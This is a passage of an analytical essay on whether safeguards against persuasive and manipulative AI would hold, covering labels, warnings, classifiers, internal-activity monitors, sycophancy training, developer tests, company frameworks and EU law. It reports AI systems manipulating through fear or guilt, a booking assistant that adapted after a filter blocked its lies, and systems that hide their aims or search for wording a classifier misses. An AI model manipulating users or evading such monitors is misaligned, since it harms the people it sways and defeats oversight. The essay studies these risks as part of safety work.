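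AI companions illustrate the second half of the dilemma. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew from week to week. If harm became apparent only after years of use, a regulator who ordered a companion withdrawn might be taking away something many users regarded as a friend.

Collingridge thought forecasting technological change was practically impossible, so he recommended choosing technologies that are "highly flexible, insensitive to error, and easy to correct", preferring a variety of them to a monopoly, and monitoring each decision so that people can reverse it. This advice is attractive for persuasive AI because it does not depend on knowing which forecast is right, but it assumes that somebody will notice the error. If a system changes what people want, they may not see the result as an error.

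In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to treating speculative technologies as though they were already on their way. He criticises debates about using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on a scale of billionths of a metre, to create radically enhanced humans. Participants start with "if this technology becomes possible", then drop the "if" and conclude that a problem demands attention now. Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not devote it to implausible futures while present technologies need scrutiny.

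One of Nordmann's examples shows how easily extrapolation misleads. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. By about 2006, they could send 40 bits a minute, or roughly five letters. Draft minutes of a workshop suggested that similar progress might bring communication close to the speed of natural speech by 2020.

Natural speech is about 150 words a minute, or some 7,200 bits by the same conversion. Patients would have reached that level around 2013 if their speed had kept growing twentyfold every four years, but would have needed about 750 years if it had kept growing by 38 bits every four years. Two measurements are not enough to tell which curve is right. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute from a woman with a brain implant. That is less than half the speed of natural speech, so the forecast was too early, though not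 absurd.

Nordmann contrasts such speculation with concern about global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any dramatic breakthrough. Worries about persuasive AI that involve false claims, flattery and hidden advertising similarly start from measured behaviour. But the idea of an input that takes control of almost anyone's mind depends on a discovery that nobody has made, so it is much more like the enhancement scenarios.

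Nordmann criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that it was important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann called the prospect incredible. He was right that failing to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen, but his dismissal was also a kind of forecast, and it was too confident, given that chatbots were beating champion debaters by 2026.

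Other philosophers reply that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance until it was too late to be useful. An unlikely outcome can also deserve attention if it would be bad enough. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as much as a certainty of losing 10. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he considers it exploratory philosophy that should not be presented as applied ethics.

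### The technological horizon

Defenders of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems in advance, have proposed a limit on how far ahead to look. This limit, called the technological horizon, takes in only the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the society that will use it. Within it, the defenders recommend asking which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given existing companies, laws and habits, rather than predicting how everything will turn out.

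For example, people can see a hazard in a chatbot that remembers private conversations and belongs to a company selling political advertising without predicting the outcome of an election. That hazard is a reason to separate the two businesses even if forecasts of a manipulated election prove wrong.

It is harder to judge whether the horizon includes transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. The proposal tentatively includes it, on the grounds that if such AI arrives within about a decade, it will probably have a similar architecture to present systems, come from the companies already leading the field and enter a world whose main institutions are still recognisable. Reasonable experts disagree, as the proposal notes.

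Similar architecture is a weak basis for predicting how persuasive a model will be. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, shares a basic design with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, but GPT-2 could barely hold a conversation, so persuasion experiments on it would have revealed little about R1. Even two versions of GPT-4o differed markedly in persuasiveness.

The social half of the argument is also weaker for persuasion than for a subject like tax law. Parliaments and courts may look much the same in ten years, but people's habits of confiding in machines are already changing quickly. Observers today can still foresee that a trusted adviser with a hidden sponsor would be dangerous, even if they cannot estimate how many people it would sway.

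### From past false alarms to this one

The sceptical inference is that past alarms about influence were exaggerated, so the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too. A simple calculation shows how much this could prove. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be a true alarm as

chance = (true alarms so far + 1) ÷ (all alarms so far + 2)

If all four historical cases were false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 6 chance (about 17%) that the fifth is a true alarm. The rule assumes that every rate of true alarms was equally likely at the outset and that the cases are alike. A 17% chance of serious harm would still justify modest precautions.

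Specific evidence can also outweigh the record of past forecasts, and an argument from history alone leaves that evidence out. A 1 in 6 chance that the alarm is justified means odds of 1 to 5. If the results of the chatbot experiments were five times as likely if the alarm is justified as if it isn't, the odds would become even. The factor of five is invented, and someone impressed by how quickly the effects fade would choose a smaller one.

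The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. People retell famous panics because they look silly afterwards, while warnings that proved correct soon become ordinary knowledge. For example, critics warned about dark patterns, and experiments confirmed that these designs can more than triple the share of people who accept an unwanted service. Adding this one true alarm to the four false ones would raise Laplace's estimate from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7, or about 29%.

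Reassuring forecasts can also mislead. The 2024 prediction that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon level off left out the added effect of conversation. Barnes's 2021 forecast that AI would become persuasive in short interactions before it could plan long campaigns seems to have held up so far. A fair record should include the misses and successes of both reassuring and alarming forecasts.

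Some warnings may look false because people acted on them. Defenders of anticipatory ethics cite biased algorithms. Researchers showed that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. The harm has so far been smaller than the research suggested it might be, and the defenders credit the warnings. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. In several of the best-known cases, such as search results and facial recognition, companies made changes only after critics had found bias in working products, so the warnings did more to limit the harm than to prevent it.

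When a predicted harm does not occur, researchers can sometimes tell whether it was prevented or was a false alarm by testing the technique where the safeguards do not apply. Subliminal advertising also failed in laboratories where researchers were free to use it, so bans cannot explain why it had so little effect. Chatbots do change opinions in the laboratory, so if large-scale AI manipulation never happens, people will have to work out whether safeguards stopped it or whether it would never have worked outside experiments.

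The remaining assumption is that the new technology resembles the old ones.

| Alarm | Main evidence at the time | Could the medium answer back? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass propaganda | Impressions of wartime campaigns | No |
| Subliminal advertising | Unsound sales figures | No |
| Filter bubbles | Reasoning about what personalised media made possible | It adjusted to clicks |
| Cambridge Analytica | The company's own claims | It could only choose which advertisement to show |
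| Persuasive chatbots | Randomised experiments | Yes |

Letters and telephones let people answer back, but each conversation needed a human persuader, which limited how many conversations there could be. A few computer programs could hold a crude conversation from the 1960s onwards, but none became a medium of mass persuasion. Chatbots are the first mass medium that can reply to an objection without a human persuader.

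Unlike earlier media, AI can answer back, and the *Levers* study measured the short-term effect of this. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than single messages, but they gave far less control over people than earlier alarmists predicted. The effect over months or years is unknown, and earlier media provide no basis for estimating it.

Most of the earlier alarms were also too vague to score. Nobody said how many points a filter bubble would add to polarisation, or by what year. The trend that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to training compute is easier to check because it predicts effects in points. Both optimists and pessimists could also publish numerical forecasts of fraud losses, reply rates or the persuasiveness of a month-long relationship.

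## Whether present safeguards would work against stronger persuaders

Nobody yet knows how persuasive later systems will be, so it matters which safeguards depend on a system's persuasiveness for their effectiveness. Present safeguards work by helping people recognise the influence, limiting the channel through which it reaches them, or changing the system's objectives.

| What the safeguard does | Examples | What has to stay true |
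|---|---|---|
| Helps someone recognise the influence | AI labels, warnings, accuracy checks, software that detects manipulative wording | People or software can spot what the later system does, and spotting it helps |
| Limits the channel | Caps on length and speed, delays on payments, calls to a known number | The system has no other route to its goal |
| Changes the system's aims | Training against flattery, ending rewards for user approval | Developers can measure the unwanted behaviour, and training removes it instead of hiding it |

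### Labels that disclose AI authorship

Labels let people know they are dealing with a machine, so they can discount its arguments or leave. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that users know this, unless it is obvious.

In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although about 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

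In conversation, labeling an AI as an AI might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

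In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that won't change its position, so they defend their own view less. This might also be why labels made no difference to single messages, since readers cannot argue back whether a person or an AI wrote them.

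People might argue harder about abortion or their own marriage than about a minor question like what time of day to exercise. The effect also depends on whether people believe AI is open to argument, and that belief could change. If they came to think it is, they might defend themselves more, though a capable persuader could discourage them by presenting its view as settled.

A label that correctly identifies a system as AI stays accurate however capable the system is, but it doesn't limit the system. Labels should help most where the influence depends on people not knowing they are dealing with AI. In the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants took a language model for a human friend, a mistake a label would have corrected. Criminals won't label their own systems, so the messaging service would have to detect them.

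### Warnings in advance

In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears found that teenagers were better at resisting a talk against letting teenagers drive if they were warned of the speaker's position ten minutes beforehand. The usual explanation is that they used the time to think of counterarguments. Tomaino's participants did less of this with an AI. Telling people that a chatbot will argue for its sponsor might therefore work better than telling them that it is a chatbot.

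In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels helped people identify the promoted books but did not clearly reduce how many people chose one. This is a reason for caution, because people may recognise a sales pitch and still find it convincing.

Other warnings teach people to recognise specific tactics. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues used YouTube advertisements to show people short films about two tactics, emotionally manipulative language and false dilemmas. Viewers became about 5% better at spotting them. The test did not show whether these viewers were harder to persuade, and such training leaves people unprepared for tactics it does not cover.

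UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) calls AI education crucial and notes that some signs of AI authorship remain. Teaching people to spot those signs will probably become outdated as quickly as the advice to look for spelling mistakes in phishing emails.

Arguing with a model may not be enough either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model to check its answers to a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it harder. The article recommends checking answers outside the chat, training staff to recognise persuasion tactics and having separate AI agents judge the output.

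Checking an AI's claims against a second source should still work when the AI is more capable, as long as that source is independent. A second AI from the same developer may share the first one's errors, and a search engine may return pages that the first AI wrote.

### Accuracy checks

Developers can instruct a model to stay truthful, or use software to check its claims against other sources. Requiring truthfulness limits some persuaders. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot promoting conspiracy theories was less than half as effective when it had to use accurate arguments.

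Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal without asking it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Some of its replies still manipulated by appealing to fear or guilt.

Checking claims by hand is also slow. The unconstrained chatbots in the contests with debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At five minutes per claim, a person would need about three hours to check a 14-minute chat. Software is much faster, but it cannot easily check a claim about the user's own life, such as "your friends have been avoiding you."

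A more capable system may also need fewer false claims to persuade people. In those contests, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a persuader with better evidence could pass every accuracy check and be no less persuasive. Accuracy checks cannot cap how persuasive a system is, but they are still worth having because people who change their minds because of true statements are less likely to end up badly wrong.

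### Detecting the mechanisms of manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues propose focusing on how a system persuades, because the results vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories could help one user and harm another who is already underweight. Their ranking of risks starts with deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting (making someone doubt their sense of reality), followed by humanlike behaviour, rapport and changes to how choices are presented. Personalisation is last because fitting an argument to someone's interests does not by itself impair their reasoning.

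This ranking may suit present chatbots better than later ones. Personalisation and rapport would matter more in a system that had interacted with someone for a year, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that personalisation can make manipulative tactics more effective.

The easiest of their mitigations to apply is a prompt that tells the model to write neutrally or avoid listed tactics, but they call this approach fragile and unpredictable. Another is a classifier, software that labels text as manipulative or not. Developers can build one by giving a language model definitions and a few examples, but attackers have evaded safety classifiers built this way.

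Classifiers work better when trained on more examples, but in earlier research on other kinds of harmful text, classifiers trained on as few as 80 labelled examples matched the best results at the time. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, which shows that software can detect at least some manipulative tactics.

A classifier is less useful when manipulation is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 8.8% of 100,000 replies are manipulative, it will flag 8,360 of them and 912 harmless ones, so about 90% of its alarms will be correct. If only 0.1% are manipulative, it will catch 95 and wrongly flag 999, so about 9% will be correct. A system that manipulated only a few susceptible users would therefore be hard to find among the false alarms.

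A system could also search for wording that the classifier misses. If each manipulative draft has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of 20 drafts passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using classifiers as reward models to train less manipulative systems. This might remove manipulative tactics, but it also rewards manipulative wording that the classifier misses. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues adapted in a similar way after a filter blocked its lies.

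Human raters have a related weakness, because they may not notice manipulation or may enjoy it. To help them, developers can have other AI systems criticise an answer or argue against it, an approach called scalable oversight. This should keep working only if the critics improve along with the persuader and do not share its blind spots. El-Sayed and colleagues also mention a suspected problem, the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to avoid a behaviour makes that behaviour easier to trigger with the right prompt, though they say the extent of the effect is unclear.

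Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A detector that reads this internal activity is unusual because it does not rely on a person to read the persuasive text and stay unmoved, so in principle it could work on a very strong manipulator. But it is hard to find, among the billions of numbers inside a model, a pattern that reliably corresponds to manipulation.

Companies already use detectors of this kind for other dangers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Manipulation of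 users would be harder to add because an unfair appeal to someone's feelings is harder to define than data theft.

### Limits on length and speed

Limits on length and speed have the best direct evidence, since chatbots held to human speed and length lost their lead over coached debaters. A length limit works regardless of content, so nobody has to recognise a persuasive tactic. It should hold back a more capable system whose main advantage is the volume of text it produces.

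A limit on message length would leave some of an AI persuader's advantages in place. In the experiment that UBC Science describes, GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader. It also agreed with people more often and gave them concrete help, such as the names of vegan brands, which would fit in a short message. Human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, but a later system might match them at that, and questions are also short.

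A persuader could also spread its words over time. At the human pace of about 350 words per conversation, one conversation a day for a month would total 10,500 words. The cap would therefore have to count all the words a persuader sent each person over weeks, from every account it used.

Such a limit would also make chatbots worse at explaining a tax form or a diagnosis. The limit makes more sense for political campaigns and advertising, where the chatbot's operator is trying to change someone's mind. Anyone running an open model can ignore a developer's limit, so the messaging service would have to enforce it.

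Delays on large payments and confirmation calls to a known number limit what a person can do immediately after being persuaded, so these safeguards depend less on the number of manipulation attempts. They protect money and passwords better than opinions, because people can change their opinions without a delay or outside confirmation.

### Training against sycophancy

If rewards for approval teach a chatbot to flatter, developers can change the rewards or train the model on examples of polite disagreement. Some recent Claude models have near-zero rates of inappropriate agreement, which suggests that a capable chatbot need not flatter.

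Such training works only on behaviour that developers can measure. They can count how often a model agrees with a mistake, but there is no standard measure of how much a chatbot has influenced someone's life over six months. A remedy that works on small models also needs testing on large ones, which may please users in subtler ways.

Less flattery could also come with more stubbornness. When the consultants challenged the model, it defended its answer instead of giving in, which is unhelpful if the answer is wrong. Developers want a model to yield to good arguments but not to mere displeasure, so a test that counts only agreement could reward stubbornness. A system with its own aims might pass such a test easily, because it has no need to flatter anyone.

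Changing a system's aims could work against manipulation tactics that nobody has thought of, since a system without the aim of manipulating people has no reason to invent any. But this kind of success is the hardest to verify, because a system that has lost the aim may behave the same in tests as one that has learned to hide it.

### How developers test for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro manipulated ("propensity") separately from how well its influence worked ("efficacy"). A model may often try to frighten people without convincing anyone, or manipulate rarely but very convincingly.

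To measure efficacy, they recorded two kinds of belief change. People who already leaned the model's way could move further in that direction, and people on the other side could cross the midpoint of the scale. They also recorded whether people would act, first in principle and then with money. In the finance study, for example, participants could ask to see a financial adviser and could stake part of a bonus on their chosen investments. The results are odds ratios:

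odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share of chatbot users who showed the change and p₀ is the share among people who read information cards instead. If the shares were 30% and 20%, the ratio would be about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

The researchers measured propensity by having a language model search the chatbot's replies for eight tactics. They had checked the model's judgments against 5,401 annotations, mostly of conversations about public policy, so they used the model only in that domain.

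The health study shows why efficacy should be tested separately. Gemini 3 Pro was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs when it had no instructions to manipulate. The version instructed to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards or the uninstructed version did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it repetitive and less engaging. If so, a safeguard against bad medical advice may have accidentally made it less persuasive.

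An efficacy test has a good chance of carrying over to a stronger system because it can detect that someone has changed their mind without identifying the tactic used. A count of eight known tactics could fall to zero even as people became easier to sway. But these studies covered only text conversations between one person and one model, and did not examine companionship, highly personalised manipulation or influence on whole groups.

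Ethics would also limit tests of a much stronger persuader. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and explained the deception afterwards. If a system could change people's beliefs so firmly that an explanation did not undo the change, researchers could not responsibly run the same test.

Replacing volunteers with simulated users avoids that problem but may distort the results. In conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated with simulated users, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. A simulated user's reactions also can't show whether a human would have changed their mind.

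Results from one task are also a poor guide to another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks for AI agents. They ranked the models in each environment by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship.

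The causes also differed. The instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models had reasons to misrepresent what they would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when they had reasons to misrepresent facts. Zaman and colleagues found this difference in five environments and confirmed it in a sixth. A more capable model finds the same task easier, so a test at one level of difficulty may not describe its behavior well.

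*CogManip* (2026) reports some evidence that capability and manipulation rise together. An AI judge scored 13 models on 15 known manipulation strategies across 1,000 scenarios. Four models, including ones from Google and DeepSeek, had markedly higher totals than the rest. All four were among the top five for general quality on a public leaderboard. The fifth, GPT-5.4, ranked second on the leaderboard but was not in the high-manipulation group. Capability may make manipulation easier, but GPT-5.4's result suggests that a developer can keep manipulation low in a capable model, at least for strategies that the judge recognises.

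### Company thresholds

A test result protects people only if someone acts on it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists harmful manipulation among the abilities that could require stronger safeguards. It sets the threshold at a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory and does not quantify it.

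Before externally releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The review can take into account whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, models across the industry could become much more persuasive without any one release seeming to add much risk.

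Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a strongly persuasive model, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and thinks social defences could work. The evidence on labels and warnings casts doubt on those defences.

OpenAI has moved the other way. In December 2023, its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each rated from low to critical. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so a persuasion rating above medium could have stopped a release.

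OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticised the company for downgrading and excluding key risks.

The new framework tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The harm from persuasion that builds up over months is not instantaneous, and nobody knows how much of it people could undo. That uncertainty seems a better reason to measure persuasion than to stop tracking it.

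The change was still in place in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical dangers, hacking and AI self-improvement as its tracked categories. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, but the announcement dealt mainly with hacking, monitoring and control of its models.

However, manipulation reappears in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control, and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

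Monitoring can reveal a coordinated campaign that no laboratory test would include. It works less well when a model subtly misleads one person at a time, and it begins only after the public has been exposed. Google DeepMind's tests could give an earlier warning, but they cannot show who will misuse the model. A company that expected much stronger persuaders would have good reason to use both monitoring and testing.

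### What European law prohibits

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under the article, official guidance may cover giving one choice more prominence, repeating a request the user has already answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

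The article covers less than this wording suggests. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace, so a chatbot that only holds private conversations does not clearly qualify. The ban exempts most small companies. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection, so a false countdown in an online shop is usually a matter for consumer law.

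Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems directly, whether or not they belong to a platform. Its main ban on manipulation requires all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
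4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only when a system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, whether or not it uses a manipulative technique.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act names no specific tactics, so it could apply to one that a later system invents. The distortion of people's behaviour need not be intended, and the Act's introductory text says that harm may accumulate over time, which matters for AI companions. It is less clear whether the word "purposefully" in Article 5 covers tactics that a model picked up in training without anyone choosing them.

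The ban would not stop a very capable system from persuading people honestly, even if it gained great influence that way. Nor does the ban cover manipulation that causes less than significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured effects below that threshold, partly because small harms to many individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

The third condition may be hard to prove for a particular person. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 26.8% when it described the books neutrally. If persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book, about 56% of the persuaded group who chose one (34.4 ÷ 61.2) would not have done so if the descriptions had been neutral. Such an experiment could show a court that the chatbot changed many decisions, but not whether it changed the claimant's.
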